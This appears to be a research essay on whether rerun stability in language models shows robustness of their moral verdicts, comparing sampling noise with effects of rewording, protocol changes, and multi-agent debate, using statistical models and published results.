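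In models with more settled views, reruns contribute much less. Across the 24 rating questions per dilemma in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, reruns accounted for a median of 9.8% of the variance, and at most 27.9% for any model configuration. But they accounted for at least half the variance in 30 of the 414 combinations of dilemma and model configuration. The calculation probably used averages over several reruns, in which case the reruns' share would be higher for single answers.

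A study outside ethics found a clearer reversal. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies to each. Sampling explained 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas and the prompt explained 4.2%. For originality, sampling explained 10.6% and the prompt 36.4%.

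Haase and colleagues explain their result by noting that several prompts were designed to encourage original ideas, but none to change how many ideas the model gave. A prompt's effect therefore depends on whether it relates to what the experimenter measures. The result rules out a general law that prompts matter more than seeds, but it doesn't show that moral verdicts are unaffected by rewording.

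### Which changes preserve the moral content

Several of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits may have altered morally relevant facts. In one surface edit, Gemini deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a dilemma about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts. A person judging the dilemma might reasonably have wanted those details.

Persuasion cues are more open to the objection, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva grant. Gemini had instructions to add a sentence and to remove statements that contradicted the cue. When it added a sentence of self-justification to one post, it deleted the remorseful "I felt bad for blowing up". The man with the Earl Grey likewise lost his closing question, which had shown that he doubted himself. Blaming him more for this may be harsh, but it is a response to a real change in the post.

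Changes of viewpoint shifted the models' verdicts from blaming one side alone towards blaming everyone or no one. The best defence of the models is that narrators tend to present themselves favourably, so a careful judge might discount a first-person account and accept the same claims from a neutral third party. That doesn't explain the pattern well, because the third-person versions should then mainly have cleared narrators. The new labels might explain it, since being "at fault" is not quite the same as being "the asshole".

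Flips caused by protocol are much harder to defend. In the prompts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's appendix, the moved instructions are also slightly reworded, but neither change adds information about the quarrel. Nor does calling an option "(A)" instead of "Case 1". Asking for an explanation first could improve a model's judgement, so some of those flips might be corrections. Even then, the standard protocol would have produced verdicts that changed once the model spelled out its reasons.

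Unlike a change of wording, order or viewpoint, a change of premise should affect a model's recommendation. In the smart-home scenario, Libert and colleagues raised the price of the upgrade from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, while Llama 3.3's and Mistral Large's recommendations hardly changed with the price. Models generally moved in a consistent direction as the stakes rose, and only 5 of the 27 model-scenario pairings scored below 0.9 on a scale where 1 means no reversals beyond chance.

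Some models also failed to adjust when an added fact settled the matter. In one version of the financial-service scenario, the legal team reported errors in the internal documents and the customer asked to read the policy online instead. In some runs, Claude still chose to answer from the documents. Across all versions of this scenario that had a clearly better option, Claude chose it about 72% of the time.

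### How far the ranking holds

Rerunning the same prompt changes verdict rates less than a paraphrase, a new protocol or a retelling does. The evidence is stronger for paraphrases and protocols than for retellings, because those changes add no moral facts. Reruns also change verdict rates less than trivial edits do for consistent models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but perhaps not for DeepSeek V3. When single answers are compared and the model is close to evenly split, a rerun can cause more disagreement than a new wording.

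The rest of the ranking is wrong, and how much a change matters morally is a poor guide to how far it will move a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's persuasion cues flipped fewer than half as many verdicts as retelling the story did, even though some of the cues added evidence about the people involved and the retelling was meant to add none. Claude's largest gap between paraphrases was 99 points, slightly more than the 94 points by which its recommendations fell when the price of the upgrade rose from a trivial fee to half a pension.

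## Why low seed variance does not show robustness

Claude Sonnet 4.6's 99-point gap between two paraphrases came with almost no disagreement among reruns of either one. An experimenter who had tried only one of them would have seen the same choice nearly 100 times in 100, and might have called the model robust. That conclusion doesn't follow, for reasons that take four steps to set out:

1. A rerun keeps the prompt and settings fixed and changes only the random draws.
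2. Reruns therefore estimate one number, the verdict rate at that exact prompt.
3. Robustness concerns how the verdict rate changes between prompts that describe the same moral facts.
4. The rate at one prompt places no limit on the rate at another, so reruns alone can't establish robustness.

Low seed variance means that the verdict rate is close to 0 or 1 for the wording tested, while robustness means that the rate is about the same for every wording of the case. Under the law of total variance, either can occur without the other. A model that always gives the same verdict on a given wording has no seed variance, even if its verdict reverses between wordings. A model that gives each of two verdicts half the time under every wording is robust despite its high seed variance.

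The argument is about what reruns can prove. It doesn't settle whether models that give consistent verdicts across reruns also tend to keep those verdicts when the wording changes.

### Four wordings of two dilemmas

Himmelreich tested how much the trolley result, and the result for the footbridge dilemma, depended on the prompt. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. The original prompt contained the dilemma's name but no description, the question "Should I pull the lever?" (or the equivalent for pushing), and an instruction to answer Yes or No. One variant changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", another replaced the name with a full description, and a third changed the question to whether the act was "morally permissible". Each model answered each version 100 times in a single day, so the nine-day drift doesn't affect the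 comparison. The table gives the share of Yes answers. The last two models, o3-mini and o3, reason before answering.

| Model and dilemma | Original | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trolley | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
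| o3-mini, footbridge | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3, footbridge | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

When the prompt described the footbridge case, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini endorsed pushing in any of 100 replies. At the 95% confidence level, this rules out a Yes rate above 3% for either model on that prompt. When the models were asked whether pushing was permissible, the Yes rate stayed at 0% for GPT-4o but rose to 92% for GPT-4o-mini. Rerunning the first prompt gave the same result for both models, so it could not show which one would change its answer.

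GPT-4o-mini's change in answer may not be a fault, because whether an act is permissible and whether someone should do it are arguably different questions. Someone can consistently hold that pushing is allowed and still advise against it, though they couldn't consistently advise it while calling it impermissible. This makes the change weaker evidence of fragility, but rerunning the "should" prompts still couldn't have shown how the model would answer the "permissible" question.

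The reordered prompt is a cleaner test because it changes only the order of two words. In the footbridge dilemma, it cut o3-mini's refusals from 86% to 52% and raised its No answers from 12% to 46%. The fall in refusals is more than five standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

Safety training can't fully explain GPT-4o's low Yes rate on the trolley problem. Himmelreich argues that, because of this training, the request for advice triggered refusals and evasions that masked a preference for pulling the lever. But the variant that described the case replaced only the sentence naming the problem, so it still asked for advice, and GPT-4o answered Yes every time. When GPT-4o answered the original prompt clearly, it chose No slightly more often than Yes.

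Even answers that are stable across wordings may not reflect a stable moral judgment. GPT-4o-mini's answers to the trolley problem barely changed across wordings, but it also answered "Yes" to a further variant that swapped the meanings of "Yes" and "No". It may have tended to write "Yes" regardless of what that answer meant for the lever.

### A seed variance of zero

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave twelve models ten questions from an international survey of values, such as how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. They ran one prompt ten times to measure seed variance. They then asked each question under 30 system prompts, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the person the model should answer as.

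Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a measured seed variance of zero on all ten questions, but on the question about homosexuality, 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer. The paper's text describes these as departures from Claude's most common answer, while the caption of the relevant chart defines them as departures from its answer to the first prompt. Only the caption can be right, because the text's definition would mean that the most common answer appeared just five times in 30. The answers would then have covered at least six points of the scale and had a standard deviation of at least 1.7, but the reported standard deviation is 1.23.

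Only four of the other 29 prompts therefore produced the answer that Claude gave in all ten reruns of the first prompt. Rerunning that prompt a thousand times would have made an unusual answer look typical of the model.

The changes may have been modest, since a standard deviation of 1.23 is consistent with many shifts of only a point or two. Some may also have been reasonable, because the system prompts asked Claude to answer as an average person in some cases and as a world citizen in another, and those people might hold different opinions.

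Nguyen and Ahmad explain that Claude's seed variance of zero arose "by construction", because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and they ran Claude deterministically. But the lack of a seed setting only prevents users from choosing the random draws, and wouldn't make replies identical. A temperature of zero could have made them nearly identical, yet the paper also describes running the commercial models at their default temperatures. Nguyen and Ahmad do warn that the zero is only a lower limit on Claude's true variation.

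A seed variance of zero is evidence about the model only if the settings allowed Claude's answer to vary. If the 30 prompts ran at a higher temperature than the ten reruns, some of the 25 changes could be sampling noise.

### What makes reruns agree

Lowering the temperature is the easiest way to reduce seed variance, but it can make a verdict more sensitive to wording. Suppose one wording puts "wrong" ahead of "permissible" by 0.1 logits and another puts "permissible" ahead by the same amount. At $T=1$, the rewording raises the rate of "permissible" from 47.5% to 52.5%, which few experiments would detect. At $T=0.1$, the rate rises from 27% to 73%, and under greedy decoding it rises from 0% to 100%. Greedy reruns of the same wording always agree, apart from rounding effects. The logits are nearly tied in every case, but at low temperatures the near-tie appears as a difference between wordings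 instead of between reruns.

Training can have a similar effect. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of next tokens that a model samples from. A value of 12 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. In Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. This would explain why the output of such assistants changes less with decoding settings, since few alternatives remain for those settings to remove.

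Some of that concentration may be stylistic. When Yang and colleagues started an untrained model's reply with a few assistant-style words, its range of options narrowed too. They suggest that the later training mostly steers models towards predictable openings such as "Sure". *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also found sharpening. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, steadily reduced uncertainty about the first token, mainly because of high-reward examples.

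Sharper probabilities can come with robustness, as they seem to have in the four large models that Shi and Scherrer found consistent across phrasings, but they don't have to. If training only doubled every logit, the effect would be the same as halving the temperature, and any rewording that had reversed the verdict would still reverse it. If training instead strengthened the same verdict under every wording, the model would become more robust. Reruns of a single prompt would look alike in both cases.

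Reruns also agree when a model keeps giving a stock refusal. Llama 3.1 8B refused the survey's questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad marked its seed variance on those questions as undefined, because counting it as zero would have given the best possible consistency score to a model that gave no verdict. Refusals can disappear when the wording changes. o3-mini refused 86% of the time on the original footbridge prompt, but when the prompt described the case, it never refused and endorsed pushing in 71% of replies.

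The answer format also lowers seed variance. Nguyen and Ahmad told the models to reply with only a number or category. This removes the variation that comes from explanations opening differently on different runs, but it doesn't make the models less sensitive to the question's wording.

A model forced to choose between two answers can also give the same word every time without having a stable judgment. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), 15 models judged 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of legal language, choosing "covered" or "not covered". Each question came in nine variants, some of which reversed the order of the answers or added a negation. The judgment was the same across all nine variants in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Random guessing would give about eight, since nine fair coin tosses all match once in 256 attempts on average.

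However, the models may not have been answering at random. A model that always wrote "yes" would also produce both judgments, because negating a question reverses what "yes" means. Its seed variance would be zero on every variant.

### Noisy dilemmas do flip more often

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results raise a serious objection to dismissing low seed variance. In their study, the Reddit dilemmas with the most variation among reruns also had the verdicts that flipped most often after an edit. If that relationship is strong, consistent reruns are at least indirect evidence of robustness.

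"Sampling Randomness as a Noise Floor in Tests of Language-Model Moral Deliberation" measures the correlation between normalized entropy and flip rate on the 200 dilemmas that each model judged 15 times. To avoid using the same reply twice, it computes entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counts flips against run 1. The correlation ranges from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, and doesn't explain the difference. The lower figures are safer to use because the body of the paper explains how they were obtained. Squaring them shows that entropy accounts for 5% to 24% of the variation in flip rates between dilemmas. The abstract's figures would imply 14% to 50%.

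Part of the correlation would also appear if the edits did nothing, because a new run of a noisy dilemma often differs from run 1. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report the flip rates that their fitted curves predict at low and high entropy. The last column of the table adds the rate at which two runs of an unedited dilemma with the same entropy would differ.

| Normalized entropy | Predicted flips after an edit | Flips expected from a rerun alone |
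|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15–25% | about 3% |
| 0.4 | 35–55% | 34–45% |

An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a 66–34 split between two verdicts, in which case two runs differ 45% of the time. At the same entropy, if the minority runs divide evenly between two other verdicts, two runs differ 34% of the time. Reruns alone could therefore produce about as many flips as the edits did at high entropy. The edits may still have had an effect there, since flip counts can miss changes in evenly split verdicts. At low entropy, reruns explain very few of the flips. On dilemmas where reruns almost always gave the same verdict, the verdict still changed after roughly one edit in five.

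*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) avoids this complication by measuring probabilities directly. It presents 155 groups of four physics problems. Within most groups, only an irrelevant detail changed, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy, and a computer algebra program confirmed that the answer stayed the same. A model counted as sensitive to a group if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 in one of the altered versions. Qwen 2.5 7B was sensitive to half of the 140 groups in the main test.

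Uncertainty about the next token helped to predict which groups were sensitive. A sensitive group scored higher than an insensitive one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of insensitive groups, the method missed 64% of the sensitive ones, so low uncertainty is only weak evidence that a group is insensitive.

Comparisons between models only partly support the objection. In the Reddit experiment, the two models with the noisiest reruns, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek, also changed their verdicts most often when the viewpoint changed. But GPT-4.1, which had the most consistent reruns, changed its verdicts most often after persuasion cues. It also changed them about twice as often as Qwen 2.5 or DeepSeek when the instructions moved to the system message. Selecting the posts for the system-message test by GPT-4.1's first verdicts probably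 raised its rate a little, but its reruns differ too rarely for this to explain most of the gap.

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) compared three models with nearly perfect rerun stability on a task outside ethics. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each picked the top 20 genes from a table of statistics, ten times per prompt. When two closely related prompts asked for this kind of list, Claude's two lists were identical, GPT-5.2's shared 17 genes, and Gemini's shared only three. The prompts differed slightly in whether they emphasised statistical significance or effect size, so some change was defensible, but rerun stability didn't predict how much each model's list would change. Stable answers could also be wrong. In a related ranking task, Claude consistently listed 20 genes per run that weren't in the table.

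In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much reruns overstate reliability. Four models answered 402 factual and mathematical questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Correctness differed more often between wordings than between reruns in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for either kind of difference. For Qwen3 8B on one set, correctness differed in 6.6% of reruns and 17.2% of rewordings. The chance of five correct answers in a row was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower when the five attempts used different wordings.

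### A margin model

A simple model explains why rerun entropy predicts flips and why many stable verdicts flip anyway. Suppose the first token is the verdict and only two verdicts are possible. Let the margin $m$ be the number of logits by which the favoured verdict leads. The temperature formula then gives that verdict a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

A rerun leaves $m$ unchanged, but a rewording shifts it by $s$. The margin becomes $m-s$, and the usual verdict reverses if $s$ exceeds $m$. The table shows what happens to a three-logit lead at $T=0.4$, the temperature van Nuenen and Sachdeva used.

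| Shift against the verdict | Remaining lead | Rate of the original verdict | Two reruns differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 99.3% | 1.3% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 78% | 35% |
| 4 | −1 | 8% | 14% |

A one-logit shift barely changes the verdicts, while a four-logit shift reverses nearly all of them. Mishra and colleagues observed the first kind of shift in the kinetic-energy problem, where Qwen gave the correct answer in all four versions even though the probability of that answer fell by nearly two thirds between the first and the last.

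Their data also suggest how large such shifts can be. They measured drops in probability in nats, where a drop of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. The largest drop in each group averaged 1.4 nats, and the maximum was 13.8. A drop in nats is a rough lower limit on the shift in a two-way margin, because the margin also depends on the probability of the alternative. Five groups that restated a quantity in different units raised the average. In groups where the altered detail was an irrelevant variable, the average was 0.5 nats. These figures come from one small model on physics problems, so they are only a rough guide for moral verdicts. GPT-4o-mini's change from 7% to 92% on the footbridge dilemma would need a shift of about five logits if the replies came from sampling at $T=1$.

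Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an account of where the shifts come from. They treat the log-probability of a token as a function of the model's internal representation of the prompt, $h$. For two prompts with nearby representations,

$$|\Delta \log p| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log p \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The first factor is how steeply the log-probability changes with $h$, and the second is the distance between the two representations. A rerun uses the same prompt, so that distance is zero apart from rounding. In the small open models that Liu and Chu tested, the representations of prompts with the same meaning started close together and moved apart as the network processed them. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't prove that the output changes much. But when Liu and Chu forced the representations to match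 at a chosen layer, sensitivity to the prompt consistently fell.

Liu and Chu also combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several sets. In nearly all the models, the template explained more of the variation in the logits than the question did. If the same held for moral questions in larger models, the choice of template could affect a margin more than the choice of dilemma.

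In the margin model, a dilemma with a small lead is both noisy on reruns and easy to reverse, so entropy and flips are correlated. But once leads are large compared with the temperature, entropy barely distinguishes between them. At $T=0.4$, a three-logit lead produces the other verdict about once in 1,800 runs, and a six-logit lead about once in 3.3 million. Fifteen runs would almost always be unanimous in both cases, although a four-logit shift would reverse only the first. This may be why the correlation was weakest for GPT-4.1, whose reruns were the most consistent and so left the least variation in entropy to correlate with flips.

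Unanimous reruns do set a minimum for the lead. If $\varepsilon$ is the highest rate of dissent that the reruns leave plausible, then

$$m \ge T \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The table gives the minimum leads in logits, using the 95% limits for $\varepsilon$ (26%, 3% and 0.3%).

| Temperature | 10 unanimous reruns | 100 unanimous reruns | 1,000 unanimous reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
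| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Unanimous verdicts are therefore better evidence of robustness at a higher temperature. A hundred matching verdicts at $T=1$ imply a lead that would survive a shift of three logits. At $T=0.1$, they are compatible with a lead that a shift of half a logit would reverse. Under greedy decoding, they show little more than which verdict is ahead. Even at $T=1$, reruns measure only the lead, not how far a particular rewording will shift it.

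The model is less useful when an explanation comes before the verdict, because each explanation can produce a different lead.

### Why high variance is more informative

High seed variance is enough to discredit a result from a single run. Sending GPT-4o the original trolley prompt a few times would show that one reply means little. In the margin model, a verdict rate between 27% and 73% at $T=1$ also means that the two verdicts are less than one logit apart, so a modest rewording could change which is more common, though a model could also be evenly split under every wording.

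Low seed variance gives no such warning. When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o whether pulling the lever was permissible, 99 of 100 replies were Yes. An experimenter who started with that wording would have had no reason to suspect that the original prompt produced a Yes only 14% of the time. The 99 replies support only the prediction that someone who sends the same text to the same system soon afterwards will probably get the same answer.

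Low seed variance reduces the number of runs needed to test robustness, but the experimenter still has to run rewordings of the prompt. If only one in a thousand reruns of a prompt gives a different verdict from the rest, running each of ten rewordings once can reveal a reversal, with about a 1% risk that noise alone would produce one.

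## Whether sampling noise stays small in longer deliberation

Most noise floors measured so far come from short answers that give a verdict and perhaps a paragraph of explanation. Models also write pages of reasoning, revise their own answers, or debate other models over many rounds. In these longer deliberations, later steps can build on an early chance difference, so a noise floor of 3% for one-shot verdicts might grow. It might also shrink if later steps correct an unusual early sample.

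Two long deliberations nearly always differ in wording, but their verdicts may still match. Hydari and Iqbal treat a different token as a source of variation and a different action or outcome as a possible consequence. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) traced how one can lead to the other. Five copies of a small Qwen model spent 20 rounds discussing which of three health-insurance systems a country should adopt. Under greedy decoding, the whole discussion repeated exactly until the experimenters slightly changed the network's internal values at a single token.

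The nudge changed the text within ten tokens in 11.8% of the 5,120 trials where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and changed nothing in the 2,560 trials where one token was well ahead. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then ran 15 of the altered discussions to the end. All 15 differed in wording from the original, but only four led to a changed preference or decision, including three that led to a different final decision. They picked those 15 cases, so these results can't be used to estimate how often a changed word changes a decision in general.

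### Two toy chains

Imagine a model that reconsiders its view at each step and reverses it with probability 0.01, whichever view it holds. Two copies start with the same view and different seeds. After $n$ steps they agree with probability

$$\frac{1+(1-2\times 0.01)^{2n}}{2}$$

which is 98% after one step and 51% after 100. By then the copies agree hardly more often than two coin tosses.

Now suppose that at each step the model switches from view A to view B with probability 0.01 and from B to A with probability 0.2. A copy that switches to B returns to A after five steps on average, so in the long run the model holds A for $0.2/(0.2+0.01)$, or 95.2%, of the time. Two copies then agree with probability $0.952^2+0.048^2$, about 91%, and further steps don't lower it.

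| Steps | Equal pull | Unequal pull, both start at A | Unequal pull, both start at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 68% |
| 3 | 94% | 95% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 92% | 76% |
| 20 | 72% | 91% | 89% |
| 100 | 51% | 91% | 91% |

The first two columns start with the same 1% of noise per step. The noise accumulates unless something pulls the model back, in which case it stays contained. In the last column, noise rises and then falls because both copies move from B to A, but at different moments. Contained noise doesn't show whether A is the better view, since the pull could come from good reasons or from a habit left by training.

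### Where a chain of reasoning forks

The toy chains give every step the same risk. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested whether this holds for real reasoning. They took one GPT-3.5 reply and, at each token, swapped in every alternative that had at least a 5% chance, then sampled 30 continuations from each.

In one question, the model had to identify an American actress by her date of birth. Its most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until about 34 tokens in, when it wrote "Mia". After that, it almost always ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some sudden changes came at words or punctuation that looked trivial. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by". Across seven tasks, the share of questions with at least one sudden change ranged from 0%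 for tracking a flipped coin to 63% for joining the last letters of four names.

With only 30 continuations, though, the estimated odds vary by chance. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two small models and 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations per alternative, and most of this variation disappeared. The odds of each answer stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, then jumped at a few points. Neither study used moral questions, but if moral reasoning behaves similarly, only a few steps in a long chain carry a high risk that sampling will change the answer.

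It follows that length alone needn't add noise. Let $p_t$ be the chance, given the text up to step $t$, that a run will end in a particular verdict. It begins at the verdict rate $p_0$ and finishes at 0 or 1. Applying the law of total variance one step at a time gives

$$p_0(1-p_0)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\big]$$

With two possible verdicts, the left side is half the chance that two runs differ. A step contributes only to the extent that its token changes the odds of each verdict, so a thousand tokens of reasoning that leave the odds unchanged contribute nothing. In the invented figures for the Earl Grey dilemma, the left side is 0.236. The first sentence's choice between opening with the girlfriend's autonomy and opening with her health accounts for 0.118 of that, or half the noise in the verdict.

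The formula can't be used to infer a long deliberation's noise floor from a short answer's, because asking the model to reason for ten pages is a different procedure with its own $p_0$.

### Reasoning models on the Reddit dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models that reason at length before answering, using the balanced sample of 1,200 texts from their protocol experiment. The models' verdicts flipped 19.4% of the time across protocols. QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was the least stable at 22.9%, and the others ranged from 17.2% for o3-mini to 18.7% for DeepSeek R1. Ordinary models had flipped on 22% to 28% of unedited posts between any two of the structured protocols, so reasoning at length did little to make verdicts more stable.

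These flips are between protocols, so they combine the effect of the protocol with sampling noise. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva don't report a noise floor for the reasoning models, meaning how often their answers change when the same protocol is rerun. If the 19.4% compares single runs, the floor could be anywhere up to roughly that figure, because two runs of one protocol can't on average disagree more often than runs of two different protocols.

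Three of the models show their reasoning, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model mark where these three re-checked a conclusion. Verdicts matched across protocols only 37.9% of the time on dilemmas with re-checking under all three protocols, compared with 76.2% on dilemmas with none. Each re-check could give a model another chance to reverse its verdict, as in the first toy chain. But a difficult dilemma could also cause both the re-checking and the disagreement. This second explanation has some support, because when one model re-checked its view of a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time, although only 45.8% of all the reasoning traces contained any re-checking. Comparing reruns of the same dilemma that contain re-checking with reruns that don't would help distinguish the two explanations.

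Madur's comparison comes closest to measuring sampling noise in longer deliberation directly. Even with reasoning mode on, verdicts varied across three identical runs on at most 7 of 100 scenarios. Sampling noise can therefore stay small over one long pass of reasoning, at least on a set where most scenarios were easy enough for all the models to agree.

### Debates and committees

In a debate, a verdict that one model reaches by chance can also influence other models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 Reddit dilemmas that had especially divided commenters. In one format, two models answered at the same time, then read each other's answers and could revise their own, for up to four rounds or until they agreed.

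Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed at first on 33.9% of dilemmas. They later agreed on 24.5% and never reached a joint verdict on the other 9.4%. Claude revised its verdict on 28.2% of all dilemmas and GPT-4.1 on only 3.1%. Because GPT-4.1 revised so rarely, at least 63% of the initial disagreements must have ended with Claude adopting GPT-4.1's first verdict. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of 1,000 debates. GPT-4.1 therefore has much more influence on the joint verdict, so debate would probably correct an unlucky first draw from Claude towards GPT-4.1's answer but adopt one from GPT-4.1.

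How much one model's verdict influences another's also depends on the format. When the models answered in turn and Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered simultaneously. Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimate that each earlier verdict in a round multiplies GPT-4.1's odds of choosing the same verdict by 9.2. If two verdicts were otherwise equally likely, this would raise the probability of choosing that one from 50% to 90%. So although GPT-4.1 resisted revision in the simultaneous format, it would pass on random variation in another model's verdict when the models answered in turn.

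Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once and warn that a rerun could change the verdicts on individual dilemmas. But their results include an accidental rerun, because each model answered the same dilemmas in two sets of debates before seeing any opponent's reply. GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in 78.8% of first answers in one set and 84.9% in the other. At least 61 of the 1,000 dilemmas therefore received a different first verdict, more than GPT-4.1 revised during either set of debates. The gap is over three standard errors, so something besides sampling probably changed, perhaps in OpenAI's service. The same share differed between sets by 0.2 percentage points for Claude and 1.0 for Gemini. Comparing the published first answers dilemma by dilemma would give a noise floor for the first round, but not for the fourth.

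Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, reran whole deliberations, but on 12 policy choices rather than personal dilemmas. On hardware they controlled, reruns were identical, so the noise floor was zero. But deliberations on 20 versions of a scenario with the same facts diverged over 20 rounds and often led to different decisions. Reruns with identical inputs also diverged on commercial services at temperature zero, where batching and other server conditions can alter a reply.

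Shimao and colleagues measured the drift by fitting an exponential growth rate to the distance between runs' average preferences. In the health-insurance scenario, the rate was 0.022 per round for five copies of one model, 0.054 when the copies had assigned roles, and 0.095 for a mixture of models without roles. Between rounds 3 and 20, those rates multiply the distance by about 1.5, 2.5 and 5. They don't show how many decisions changed, because a small gap multiplied by five can still be small. Decisions were often less sensitive to wording when the agents judged once, independently, than when they went through full deliberation. Letting the agents draw on only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 slowed the drift in all four scenarios tested, which suggests that repeatedly reusing old arguments is part of the cause.

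A model from physics shows how conformity can produce such amplification. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, starts from a standard equation for the average position $m$ of a large group choosing between two options, where −1 and 1 mean unanimity:

$$m_{t+1}=\tanh\left(\frac{J\,m_t+h}{T}\right)$$

$J$ is the strength of conformity, $h$ a shared bias and $T$ the noise, which Okawa identifies with sampling temperature. With no bias and $J/T=2$, a chance split of 60–40 becomes 97–3 after four rounds, and a split of 40–60 becomes 3–97. At $J/T=0.5$, both splits become nearly even. Strong conformity can thus turn a chance majority into near-unanimity that another seed would reverse. A shared bias instead sends most runs to the same side. In Okawa's experiments, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents choosing investments at low temperatures settled within a round or two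 on portfolios tilted towards US stocks. Higher temperatures weakened the tilt. Reruns of a biased committee could therefore agree closely because of the shared bias, regardless of the merits.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) found some signs that sampling noise stays contained. They had two copies of a model debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When they repeated selected debates with three seeds, the final replies fell in similar regions of a numerical map of meaning and style. In separate discussions where neither copy had a side to defend, each model settled at its own typical level of support for the proposals. However, the similarity of texts across three seeds doesn't measure how often repeated runs reach the same verdict.

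Deliberation may take a group of language models outside the range of its opening views, which *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports for some model families. This can't happen in classical models of opinion change, where people average one another's views.

None of these studies reran complete moral debates or rounds of moral self-revision enough times to show how often the final verdict changes by chance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that deliberation over several turns could change the stability they measured in single answers.

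### Seed pairs and premise pairs

A one-shot floor can't replace the missing measurements. In the unequal toy chain, two copies that start at A differ 2% of the time after one step and 9% after 100. If an experimenter added an irrelevant premise, let the model deliberate for 100 steps and compared the result with the one-step floor, they would mistake seven percentage points of noise for an effect of the premise.

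The noise floor has to be measured on deliberations of the same length as those being tested, and at the same stage. A seed pair is two complete runs from the same text with different seeds, while a premise pair is one complete run from the original text and one from the edited text, also with different seeds. The effect of the premise is how much more premise pairs disagree than seed pairs do, with seed-pair disagreement averaged over the two texts.

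Suppose a new premise cuts the chance of leaving view B from 0.2 to 0.05. The versions with and without the premise both start at view A.

| Pair, after 100 steps | Chance of different verdicts |
|---|---|
| Two runs of the original | 9.1% |
| Two runs of the edited version | 27.7% |
| One run of each | 19.8% |

The seed pairs disagree 18.4% of the time on average, 1.4 points less than the premise pairs. This gap is the square of the premise's actual effect, a 12-point fall in the share of runs ending at A (0.12² ≈ 0.014). Comparing the premise pairs only with the original's seed pairs would give a gap of 10.7 points, mostly because runs of the edited version disagree with each other more often than runs of the original do.

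After one step, however, this premise has no effect, because both versions move away from A with the same probability, so a short test would miss it. Other premises have their largest effect early. One that changes only the opening view, from A to B, makes a difference of 79 points after one step of the original chain, 9 after ten and less than one after 20, so a long test would miss it.

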